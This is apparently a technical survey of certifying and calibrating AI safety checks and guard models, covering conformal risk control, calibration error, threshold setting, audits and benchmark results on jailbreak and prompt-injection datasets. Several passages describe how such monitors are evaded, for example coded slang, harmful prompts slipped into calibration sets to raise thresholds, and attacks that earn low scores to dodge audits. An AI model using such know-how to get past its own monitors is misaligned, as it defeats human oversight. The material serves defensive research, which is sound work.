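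### When the errors are too common to certify

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks when any such method can succeed for language models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. The system releases an output if its score is good enough and otherwise abstains. The operator wants to limit the average error among released outputs.

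If the average error without abstention is μ and the limit is α, with μ above α, then the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (*M* − α)

of its inputs, where *M* is the largest possible error on one output, usually 1. The proof is short. Suppose the system releases a share *p* of outputs. The released ones contribute at most α*p* to the overall error, and the others contribute at most *M*(1 − *p*). These have to add up to at least μ, which limits how large *p* can be. For example, a model with an error of 24% and a limit of 10% must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. That minimum is attainable if the score ranks errors perfectly and the worst errors are common enough. If the score has no relation to the errors, the system has to abstain on everything.

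This result is less of an obstacle for rare harms. To reduce the share of harmful requests among those it passes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the example service has to hold back at least 99 of its 10 million daily requests. The difficulty is finding those 99 and collecting enough data to prove the reduction.

Kotte also compares three bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, using 90% confidence and limits from 5% to 20%. Hoeffding's bound, which assumes that losses vary as much as possible, certified a threshold for 51 combinations. The empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variation in the data, did so for 72, and a method based on betting did so for 80. None of the certified thresholds exceeded its limit on the test data in the main run. Most combinations failed because the models made too many errors, with an average error between 33% and 80% on seven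 of the eight datasets.

In the betting method, the operator starts with an imaginary $1 and, before seeing each example's loss, bets that it will be below the limit. If the true error rate is at or above the limit, these bets cannot make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 1 in 10. An operator who reaches $10 can therefore certify the threshold with 90% confidence.

No bound is best in every case. At a limit of 30%, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 combinations, the betting bound 41 and Bernstein's 35. Bernstein's bound certified fewer because it includes an extra penalty that outweighs its advantage when losses vary a lot. An operator who only counts misses can use the exact binomial bound instead.

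### Certifying several checks together

Suppose an operator wants two checks in sequence to miss at most 1% of harmful requests between them, with 95% confidence. One way is to certify each check separately. The combined miss rate can't exceed the sum of their individual miss rates, so each check gets a limit of 0.5%. Both certificates have to be right, so each needs 97.5% confidence. Each check must then catch all of 736 harmful examples.

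Running the examples through the whole sequence and counting the ones that get past it takes fewer examples. It needs 299, the same as for one check. It also accounts for any overlap between the two checks' misses, whereas certifying each check separately requires assuming the worst possible overlap. But the certificate covers only this combination, so replacing either check means starting again.

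The second check in the example service misses 5% of harmful requests, so no threshold on the first check can bring the combined miss rate down to 1%. The operator has to adjust both thresholds. Learn then Test can be used here, with each pair of thresholds as a candidate. Pairs have no natural order from strict to loose, but the operator can use separate data to choose an order. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes the test for any number of thresholds.

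The operator can also certify several error rates at once, such as a miss rate below 1% and a refusal rate below 0.1% on harmless requests. The operator certifies a pair of thresholds only if it passes the test for both rates.

Agents raise the same issue because one task may involve many actions. Ray first divides the limit on the chance of an unsafe task by the number of actions. With a 1% limit and 20 actions, each action gets a limit of 0.05%, and the average-case rule needs at least 1,999 harmful actions. Ray then shows that setting the threshold on whole tasks avoids this division and reduces the minimum to 99 labelled tasks.

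However, whole-task data recorded without any blocking do not show how an agent responds when a check blocks an action. Ray describes two agents that behave identically until this happens. One then stops, while the other tries a different harmful action. To tell them apart, the operator has to test them with the check switched on.

### What the limit does not cover

A 1% miss rate is an average over harmful requests, not the chance that any given one gets through. The check may catch a plainly worded request for malware every time and miss the same request in coded slang every time. If requests in slang make up 1% of harmful traffic and the check catches the rest, the guarantee still holds. But an attacker who reuses the slang changes the traffic, so new requests are no longer exchangeable with the labelled data and the guarantee no longer applies.

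The average miss rate can also hide large differences between topics. Suppose 95% of harmful requests concern fraud and 5% concern biological weapons. A check that catches all the fraud requests but misses a fifth of the weapons requests has a miss rate of 1%. To rule this out, the operator needs enough examples of each topic. Certifying ten topics at 1% each, with 95% confidence that all ten certificates are right, takes 528 examples per topic under the simplest correction for multiple tests, or 5,280 in total. The same applies to languages or groups of users.

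The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. Suppose a set contains 305 harmful requests, and reviewers label six of them harmless because the wording disguises the harm. If the check misses the same six, the operator sees 299 harmful examples with no misses and certifies a miss rate of at most 1%, when the true rate on the set is 2%. Reviewers and the model are likely to miss the same requests when the same features mislead both.

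Finally, the guarantee can fail when traffic changes. If 3% of harmful requests are now of a new kind that the check never catches, a 1% miss rate rises to almost 4%. The miss rate at a fixed threshold can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new harmful traffic, which is roughly the share that has changed. "Conformal Risk Control", by Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives a bound based on this distance for arbitrary changes. Operators rarely know the distance in advance, but they can sometimes measure the change and correct for it.

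### Correcting for a known change

Suppose the threshold-setting data contain 900 fraud requests and 100 malware requests, but harmful traffic is now half fraud and half malware. The operator can weight each example by its kind's current share of harmful traffic divided by its share of the data. A fraud example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a malware example gets 0.5/0.1, or 5, so missing one malware example counts as much as missing nine fraud examples.

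The average-case rule becomes

(total weight of missed examples + weight of the new request) / (total weight of all examples + weight of the new request) ≤ limit

The threshold can therefore differ slightly from one request to the next. Without weights, a 1% limit allows the check to miss any nine of the 1,000 examples. With weights, when the new request concerns malware, the check may miss one malware example or nine fraud examples, but not both. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which a standard formula puts at about 360 rather than 1,000.

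To use this method, the operator has to observe the new traffic but does not need to label it. A classifier trained to distinguish old requests from new ones can estimate the weights. The chance that a request with a given text is harmful must also have stayed the same. If people start using an innocent phrase as a code for something dangerous, the weights will be wrong. The guarantee is exact only for the true weights, and Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the effect of estimating them to future work. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of request that is absent from the old data.

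### Adjusting the threshold during use

An operator who can't describe a change in advance can adjust the threshold as results come in. The standard method is adaptive conformal inference. For the miss rate, the update after each harmful request is

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (limit − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the request got through and 0 if the check caught it, and γ is the size of the adjustment. With a limit of 1% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the threshold by 0.0099 and each catch raises it by 0.0001. The threshold stays level when there are 99 catches for every miss.

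Adding up the updates shows why this works. The threshold's net movement equals γ times the difference between the number of misses the limit allows and the number that occurred. If scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold can't move much further than 1, so after *T* harmful requests the average miss rate is within about 1/(γ*T*) of the limit. This holds for any sequence of requests, even if they aren't exchangeable, provided the system flags everything when the threshold reaches the bottom of the range.

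The method is slow when harm is rare. With γ = 0.01, it takes 10,000 harmful requests to bring the average within one percentage point of the limit. The example service receives 100 a day, so this takes 100 days. Setting γ to 0.1 reduces the wait to ten days, but a single miss then lowers the threshold by 0.099, which could cause many false alarms.

Even then, the guarantee covers only a long-run average. A system that misses every harmful request on one day and none on the next 99 meets a 1% limit. That may be tolerable for spam, but the guarantee offers little protection if an organised attack happens on the bad day.

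The update also requires the operator to know about misses. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for traffic that changes over time typically assume that the true label arrives after every case. Some newer methods need less feedback. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) proves that a similar update meets its target on average when the operator sees results only for the options it selected. In that problem, the operator can see a failure because none of the selected options works, whereas a safety check's misses usually give no such signal.

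*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses partial feedback such as users' reactions to answers. This could work for factual errors, but someone who has just received help with malware has no reason to complain. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lists another possibility, where the operator learns about errors on only some rounds, as in a random audit. Auditing 1% of passed requests in the example service would mean reviewing 95,000 a day, and it would find a missed harmful request about once every 100 days.

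Kotte proves that some guarantees are impossible under arbitrary change. Suppose a system's error can be observed only on the outputs it releases, and the guarantee is that the average error among them will stay within the limit at all times, with some stated probability. An adversary can wait for the first released output and make it wrong, which brings the average error to 100%, so the system can meet the guarantee only by releasing nothing.

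Kotte concludes that the solution is full feedback, which includes labels for outputs the system withholds, and describes a monitor that uses it. But the adversary in the proof could do the same to a system with full feedback, because each label arrives only after the release. The monitor instead guarantees a bound, for each threshold, on the average expected error over all past cases that scored well enough, including those the system withheld. It can detect a change once enough errors have accumulated, but it can't ensure that the next output is safe.

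If harmful requests can change completely overnight, no record of past requests can guarantee a limit on a safety check's miss rate the next morning. The operator needs either a reason to believe that traffic changes slowly or a check that can recognise the new requests before the model answers them.

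## How well risk scores are calibrated, and what follows for the guarantees

Risk control needs labelled harmful requests, which are scarce, so an operator may instead rely on the risk scores themselves. For example, the operator might read a score of 0.0001 as a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm and let the request through. This is safe only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 1 in 10,000 requests with a score of 0.0001 is harmful, and likewise for every other score.

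Researchers usually measure the calibration of a guard model's confidence in its verdict. Most guard models answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes the probabilities the model gives the two words and rescales them to add up to 1. A model that then gives "unsafe" a probability of 3% is 97% confident in "safe", and it is calibrated at that level if 97% of the verdicts it gives with that confidence are correct.

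The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts requests into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of requests. Liu and colleagues use 15 bins. This invented example has 1,000 requests in three:

| Confidence | Requests | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
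|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 86% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.9 percentage points, written as 10.9% in papers. The model is overconfident because its confidence is higher than its accuracy in every bin.

A check can have a low ECE and still be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the service with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a program that gave every request a score of 1 in 100,000 would have an ECE of zero.

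### Two kinds of promise

Calibrated scores can guarantee a limit on the share of harmful requests among those that pass. If the operator passes only requests that score below *t*, that share is at most *t*, because it equals the average score of the passed requests. This does not guarantee any level of recall. With *t* at 1 in 10,000, the program that scores every request the same stays within the limit and passes all 100 harmful requests. If 9.5 million requests pass each day, the limit allows 950 harmful ones, more than nine times as many as the service receives.

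If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the operator could do better by adding up the scores of the passed requests. The sum is the expected number of harmful requests among them, so it estimates the misses without any labels. But tiny errors in the scores ruin the estimate. If each of the 9.5 million scores is too high by one in a million, the sum is too high by 9.5 requests a day, when the true number of misses is one.

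Risk control makes a different promise, a limit on an error rate such as the miss rate. *CORA* (2026), which describes a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, sets its threshold this way and notes that the guarantee does not depend on the model's calibration. (Its limit applies to the share of all proposed actions that are unsafe and that the agent carries out. With a 1% limit and half of all proposed actions blocked, up to 2% of the actions the agent does carry out could be unsafe.)

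The guarantee depends only on the order of the scores. If the operator squares every score or divides it by 1,000 and then recomputes the threshold, the same harmful example determines the new threshold and the system flags the same requests. Improving calibration without changing the order therefore neither strengthens the guarantee nor reduces false alarms.

Guaranteeing a low miss rate causes many false alarms when many requests have the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and finds that 99.8% of its scores are at zero or one. Suppose that 3% of harmful requests score zero, along with most harmless ones. To bring the miss rate down to 1%, the operator has to lower the threshold to zero, which flags every request. A strict limit on false alarms causes a similar problem. In the paper,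 the reasoning model kept about a tenth of its recall when only 1% false alarms were allowed.

An operator can also skip the correction for chance and choose a threshold at which the error rate in the labelled data is acceptable. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this on simulated data, with 200 labelled cases and a 5% limit on the share of errors among accepted cases. The true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. With certified thresholds, it never exceeded the limit in these simulations, but those thresholds often accepted almost no cases. On real recordings of faulty machines, where the scores were only slightly better than guessing, certified thresholds accepted almost no cases even with a 20% limit.

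### A test with mathematical reasoning

In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning a better confidence score can save under the same guarantee. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in several ways and let it stop reasoning early, either when its confidence was high enough to answer or when its confidence stayed so low that more reasoning would probably be wasted. They chose the thresholds for both cases with Learn then Test.

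All the methods compared stayed within the error limit on a set of competition problems, but they used different amounts of computing. One model had been trained only on whether its final answers were right. Its thresholds were too cautious, so it used extra tokens and exceeded the target accuracy. A second model stated its confidence in words and tended to repeat a few values. Its actual accuracy changed in steps as the target changed, because no threshold can separate cases with the same score.

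For the third model, the researchers rewarded a wide gap in confidence between promising and unpromising points in the same line of reasoning. They measured this confidence with a probe on the model's activations. This model's accuracy followed the target most closely, and the model used substantially fewer tokens than the first model at a similar target.

ECE would not have predicted this result. The paper's main comparison reports an ECE of 4.5% for the first model and 7.0% for the third on the same problem set, although the third did better on average across five problem sets. An operator who wants to save computing should therefore compare the savings directly. The experiment also had an advantage over safety checks, because wrong answers to mathematics problems are common and easy to recognise.

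### When scores are slightly wrong

If every score can be off by as much as *e*, the share of harmful requests among those scored below *t* is at most *t* + *e* instead of *t*. With *t* at 1 in 10,000 and *e* at 10 percentage points, the limit is 10.01%. The guarantee is then useless, because it would allow about 951,000 harmful requests a day among the 9.5 million that pass.

An ECE of 10% is an average, so scores near zero may be far more accurate than that, but ordinary test sets are too small to show it. To confirm with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 passed requests is harmful, the operator has to label 29,956 randomly chosen passed requests and find none harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses about 1,400 items in total, from seven benchmarks, which is a reasonable number for comparing models but far too few for this purpose.

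### Scores learned on half-harmful data

Even a score that is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark can be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in use. Benchmarks and training sets often contain about as many harmful examples as harmless ones, while live traffic contains very few. Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

odds in live traffic = odds from the score × (odds of harm in live traffic / odds of harm in the training data)

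A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. If half of the training data was harmful but only 1 in 100,000 live requests is, the corrected odds are 9 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.00009. A live request needs a score of 0.99999 to have an even chance of being harmful. The cost-based threshold of 1.3 in a million corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.12.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that makes the assumption about the base rate explicit. The model fills in hidden parts of a text, first when told that the text is safe and then when told that it is unsafe. The difference in how well it fills them in estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The model converts this estimate into a probability by assuming that half of all texts are unsafe, as in its training data, but an operator can use a different base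 rate.

The correction works only if the harmful and harmless examples in the training data each resemble live requests of the same kind. Test sets often include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one about killing a mosquito. Ordinary requests are easier to recognise as harmless, so a likelihood ratio learned from dangerous-sounding examples may be wrong for them.

The correction also magnifies small errors near the ends of the scale. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one percentage point, so mistaking one for the other hardly affects the ECE. After correction, 0.99 becomes about 0.1% and 0.999 becomes about 1%, a tenfold difference in risk.

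The base rate can change which check looks best. Hu compares models by adding up their errors, weighted by how common harm is. When at most 5% of content is harmful and a miss counts the same as a false alarm, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest total. This general-purpose model misses 54% of harmful items but raises few false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, flagging nothing would give a lower total than using OLMo unless a miss were about 21,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

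### Measurements on guard models

Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of guard models' calibration in October 2024, testing nine models on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on models' responses, at 11.4%. Several models, including three versions of Llama Guard, were overconfident. On the dataset the researchers examined most closely, Llama Guard's confidence was above 90% for most of its verdicts.

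Calibration was much worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% on these prompts, compared with 12.1% to 30.8% on the responses to them. WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the prompts, but it was still 34.9% even though WildGuard classified them well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) of 92.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that attack prompts differ more from ordinary text than the responses do. If so, checking the response gives an operator a more trustworthy score during an attack than checking the prompt.

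They also found that the wording of a prompt can distort the score for a response. When they replaced the response with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave it a 62.9% chance of being safe after a safe prompt but 16.4% after an unsafe one.

Calibration errors of around 10% are still common in 2026. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models on seven datasets and found average ECEs from 8.75%, for their own model, to 25.8%. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking harmful text above harmless text, yet its ECE was 13.8%. Llama Guard 4 had a higher ECE (12.7%) than Llama Guard 3 (9.5%). Llama Guard 4 also did more than twice as badly as any other model on a measure that penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

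These figures look better than those from 2024, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured calibration. For Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 14.5%, while Lek and colleagues report 7.7%. Training can actually improve calibration, though. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to be less sensitive to changes in wording, which cut ECE by 35% to 40% for Llama Guard models on one dataset. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23% afterwards.

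Hu compares dedicated guard models with small general-purpose models that he prompts to act as moderators. About half of the items are harmful. These are some of the results, with the guard models in the first four rows:

| Model | ECE | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 7.6% | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 9.2% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15.5% | 34.5% | 4.8% |
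| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.8% | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 7.7% | 84.8% |

(The guard models' figures leave out one benchmark on everyday morality, and Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage on benchmarks that overlap with their training data.)

OLMo has a lower ECE than Gemma but misses seven times as many harmful items, because its scores are much less well calibrated on harmful items (ECE of 31.0%) than on harmless ones (6.3%). Almost all live traffic is harmless, so OLMo's overall ECE there would be close to 6.3%, and an operator who looked only at that average would not see the poor calibration on harmful items.

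Outsiders can't measure every model this way. OpenAI's interface does not provide token probabilities for GPT-5.4 mini, so Hu could record only the model's verdicts and the confidence it stated in words.

### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for overconfidence. The operator converts each score to log-odds, divides by a number *T*, called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. With *T* = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.82, while a score of 0.5 stays the same. The operator chooses the *T* that best fits a set of labelled cases.

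Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six were substantially overconfident. Scaling reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6, to between 3.5% and 11.8%. It changed no verdicts at the 0.5 threshold. It also kept the scores in the same order, so it could not improve the choice of cases for human review.

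Rescaling does matter to an operator who calculates a threshold from costs. Hu's temperature for Gemma-2-9B is 6.2. If the operator applies the cost formula's threshold of 0.12 to scores that haven't been rescaled, requests at the threshold have about a 7 in a million chance of being harmful in the example service, instead of 1.3 in a million.

Hu fitted and tested each temperature on random halves of the same data. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one dataset and applied it to others, and the benefit nearly disappeared. No guard model's average ECE on prompts fell by more than 2.2 points, and MD-Judge's average on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. On jailbreak prompts, the average ECE across six models fell only from about 51% to 49%.

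Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The operator gives the model an empty input, measures its bias towards one verdict, and corrects every score accordingly. Liu and colleagues found that this lowered the average calibration error on jailbreak prompts to about 44%, but raised WildGuard's average error on ordinary prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%.

With enough labels, an operator can instead use binning, which means sorting requests into bins by score and replacing each score with the share of requests in its bin that reviewers found harmful. Binning can correct errors that a single temperature can't, such as scores that are too high for some requests and too low for others. But it needs many labels where harm is rare. In a bin where 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, 100,000 labels yield about ten harmful cases, and the estimate will typically still be off by about a third. Binning also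 gives every request in a bin the same score, so a threshold must flag the whole bin or none of it. This can cause more false alarms than the original scores did.

### Calibration within groups

A score can be right on average and wrong for particular kinds of request. Suppose 1,000 requests each score 2%, and 20 of them are harmful, which matches the score. If 900 of the requests are in English and nine of those are harmful, the rate for English is 1%. The other 100 requests include 11 harmful ones, a rate of 11%. An operator who trusts the score will check the English requests too often and the others too rarely.

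Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) measures it by the highest expected calibration error (ECE) in any group, so that a large error in a small group is not averaged away.

Multicalibration requires someone to decide which groups matter, and Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGrad* that this is one reason companies have rarely used it. In their method, developed at Meta, the operator names only features, such as a user's country or age. The method then trains a series of small decision trees to correct the existing score, using both the features and the score as inputs. A correction for one group can worsen calibration for another, so the method repeats the process on the corrected scores until the error on held-out data begins to rise.

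Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In a comparison across more than 120 of them, it improved ECE for 86.0% and a measure of ranking quality for 76.7%. Corrections that differ between groups can improve the ranking because they change the order of requests from different groups, whereas a single temperature leaves the order unchanged. After such a correction, the operator has to set the threshold again. The results cover Meta's models in general, so they do not show how much MCGrad would improve a safety check.

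When harm is rare, the lowest-scoring training examples may include no harmful ones purely by chance, and the trees could then push such scores to zero. Tax and colleagues prevent this by requiring enough total uncertainty in every group that the trees create. For rare harms, this total is roughly the expected number of harmful requests in the group. A million requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm contribute only about ten to the total, so extra harmless traffic adds little.

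A limit certified on average can be exceeded for some kinds of input. Zhou and Wang set one threshold for a detector of AI-generated images, meant to keep fakes to at most 20% of the images it accepted. The actual share was at most 2% for two image generators and between 23% and 30% for two others, Midjourney and VQDM.

A second approach is to set a threshold for each group and use the strictest one everywhere. In simulations with a 10% limit and new groups at test time, this cut the share of trials over the limit from 27% to 1%, but it also cut the share of cases the system accepted from 62% to 2%. Neither approach helps with a group that no recorded feature identifies.

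### When the protected model changes

A probe's scores can shift when the developer updates the model whose activations the probe reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) shows that a fixed threshold can then fail even if the probe still ranks requests well. A test based on ranking quality detected only 1.9% of the damaged cases in the main experiment, while a test based on the scores of stored harmless prompts detected 91.8%.

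The operator can reset the threshold using only harmless prompts, so that it flags the intended share of them. This needs no new labels, and it restored the false alarm rate in all nine configurations in the main experiment. It does not certify the miss rate, because it uses no harmful examples.

Attackers can also push the new threshold up by hiding a few harmful prompts in the harmless set, because the threshold sits just below that set's highest scores. When the researchers replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

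### Random audits

Recalibration needs labels from requests on both sides of the threshold, but a staged check provides them mostly for escalated requests. The operator can get the missing labels by having people review a random sample of the requests that were not escalated.

If the operator audits 1% of passed requests, or 95,000 a day in the example service, each missed request it finds represents about 100 in the whole traffic. If 100 days of audits, or 9.5 million reviews, found none, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 299 harmful requests had got through in that time, or about three a day. With about 99 harmful requests escalated each day, the first check's miss rate would then be at most about 3%. If the audits found one miss, which is the average number they would find, the upper limit would rise to nearly five a day.

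The operator can find misses sooner by auditing suspicious requests more often. Suppose reviewers read 10% of the 500,000 passed requests with the highest scores and 0.5% of the other 9 million, which is still 95,000 requests a day. If four-fifths of the misses are in the first group, the audit finds one about every 12 days instead of every 100. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator counts each miss found in the first group as 10 and each found in the second as 200. The estimate becomes less reliable if attackers have learned to get very low scores, because almost all the misses are then in the group that reviewers seldom read.

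Human review of 95,000 requests a day would cost $475,000 at $5 each. Running the $0.002 second check on them instead would cost $190. If that check wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, people would have to read about 950 of those a day, which would cost another $4,750. The cheaper audit cannot find harmful requests that both checks miss, so the operator still needs people to read some of the requests the second check passes.

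## Benchmark experiments with certified thresholds and staged checks

Researchers test a certified threshold by randomly splitting a labelled dataset, setting the threshold on one part and counting errors on the other. The random split makes the two parts exchangeable, so the proof's main assumption holds by design. This test can reveal a method that exceeds its error limit even under ideal conditions, or one that stays within the limit only by flagging almost everything. Similar tests measure how much accuracy a staged check gains or loses by sending only some cases to the better checker.

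### Monitoring a response while the model writes it

Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors that follow a response as it grows. At each step, a checker scores everything written so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the risk score passes the threshold. A long response therefore creates many chances for a false alarm. If each of 20 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt 18% of harmless responses. The researchers therefore set the threshold using whole responses, counting a harmless response as a false alarm if its score passes the threshold at any step.

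The main experiments limit the false alarm rate, so the monitor is guaranteed to interrupt few harmless responses, but not to catch most harmful ones.

The first experiment used mathematics problems and counted wrong answers as harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. The checker was a 7-billion-parameter model that judges individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Thresholds set with the average-case rule and with the high-confidence rule both kept false alarms within the limit.

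They compared these thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, a sequential test related to the betting method described earlier. After each step, e-valuator estimates how many times likelier the scores so far would be in a wrong solution than in a correct one. For a correct solution, the true ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so raising the alarm at 20 should keep the false alarm rate to at most 5%. The version that uses this rule exceeded its false alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5% or 10%, probably because the proof applies to the true ratio, while e-valuator estimates it with classifiers trained on labelled data. The other version chooses its alarm level from a separate set of correct solutions, and it stayed within the limit.

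The sequential tests caught at least as many wrong solutions as the simple thresholds, but later. On average, the simple thresholds raised an alarm about halfway through a solution. An early alarm is valuable for harmful text because the user may already have read whatever came before the alarm.

The second experiment used two sets of harmful interactions. One consists of conversations in which testers tried to get harmful answers from a model, and Llama Guard checked these. The other, FineHarm, consists of single exchanges, which a small model trained on other FineHarm examples checked. Every monitor kept its false alarms within the limit on both sets. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm but levelled off below 80% on the conversations.

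A third experiment replaced the dedicated mathematics checker with a signal that needs no extra model, the probability that Mistral gave to its least likely token in each step. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, the monitors caught about half of the wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% with the dedicated checker. The guarantee on false alarms holds for both signals.

These limits are loose for a large service. In the example service with 10 million requests a day, a 30% false alarm rate means 3 million false alarms a day. Even 5%, the strictest limit in that experiment, means 500,000. An operator could accept that many mistaken escalations, but not that many mistaken refusals.

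Schirmer and colleagues also set thresholds to limit the miss rate, which the sequential tests in their comparison cannot do. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but there were many false alarms when the limit was strict. They tried this only on mathematics, so their experiments on harmful conversations leave out the guarantee that a safety team would want most.

### Certifying the instructions of a guard model

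Setting a threshold requires a score, and some commercial models do not supply one. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) point out that Anthropic's interface for Claude returns no token probabilities and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. An operator who uses such a model as a guard gets only a verdict, "block" or "allow", and can adjust the guard only by rewriting its instructions.

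The researchers treat each set of instructions, or prompt, as a candidate in Learn then Test. Their simpler method, CPS, writes 20 prompts using training data and then tests them on separate labelled attacks. The operator wants 90% confidence that every certified prompt is within the limit on the miss rate, so each test is allowed a 0.5% chance of wrongly certifying a prompt. CPS then picks the certified prompt that allows the most harmless inputs.

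Certification can be demanding when there are few examples. On the Deepset dataset, which had 149 attacks for certification, a prompt could miss at most five (3.4%) to pass at a 10% limit. On the larger BIPIA dataset, with 903 attacks, it could miss about 7%. CPS found no prompt it could certify in four of the 12 combinations of dataset, guard model and limit.

The second method, CRISP, keeps writing prompts based on how earlier ones performed. In each of 20 rounds, it asks a language model to revise a certified prompt to block fewer harmless inputs and an uncertified prompt to catch more attacks. Ordinary Learn then Test does not allow this, because prompts revised in response to the certification data may overfit it. CRISP therefore restricts the information the search receives. It first calculates an upper limit on a prompt's miss rate from the training data, then checks whether the certification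 data support that limit. If they do, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. If they don't, it receives a rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed allowance. The search ends when the allowance runs out.

CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 combinations. These are its results on BIPIA, where the attacks are instructions hidden in documents that the model reads:

| Limit on the miss rate | Guard model | Miss rate on test data | Harmless inputs blocked |
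|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GPT-4o mini | 2% | 42% |
| 10% | GPT-5.4 mini | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 14% |
| 20% | GPT-5.4 mini | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | GPT-4o mini | 20% | 14% |
| 30% | GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 11% |

Every prompt that either method certified stayed within its limit on the test data. GEPA, a standard prompt optimiser that aims for average accuracy, produced prompts that missed 33% and 40% of the BIPIA attacks with the same two guard models. PIGuard, a dedicated classifier, missed 15% and blocked 14% of harmless inputs, about the same as the certified prompts at a 20% limit. Certification let the operator choose a maximum miss rate in advance and get a prompt that met it, but the resulting guard was not much better than the best existing one.

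To test whether the limits hold across different splits of the data, Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA splits 50 times and ran CRISP on each. At a 20% limit, it certified a prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 stayed within the limit on the test data. At a 30% limit, all 50 splits had a certified prompt that stayed within the limit. The guarantee allows about one failure in ten. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits, so CRISP was stricter than the limits required and blocked some harmless inputs as a result.

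Even the strictest of these limits would let through ten of the example service's 100 daily harmful requests. To certify a 1% limit on BIPIA with its 20 candidates, CPS would need a prompt that missed at most one of the 903 attacks.

### Certifying by the guard's own opinion

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a system that rewrites a response while producing it. After each claim (roughly a sentence), a guard model scores the text so far. If the "safe" score does not exceed the highest unsafe score by a set margin, the system deletes the latest claim and has the model write it again. If the model gets stuck, the system adds random noise to the model's internal state to produce something different.

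They tested several margins with two Llama 3.1 models on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests. The requests included added strings of characters optimised to defeat the models' own refusals. Average risk stayed below the 10% limit at every margin tested. The system took about seven seconds per response, or under five when it stored intermediate results. Writing ten complete responses and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds and produced a higher average risk.

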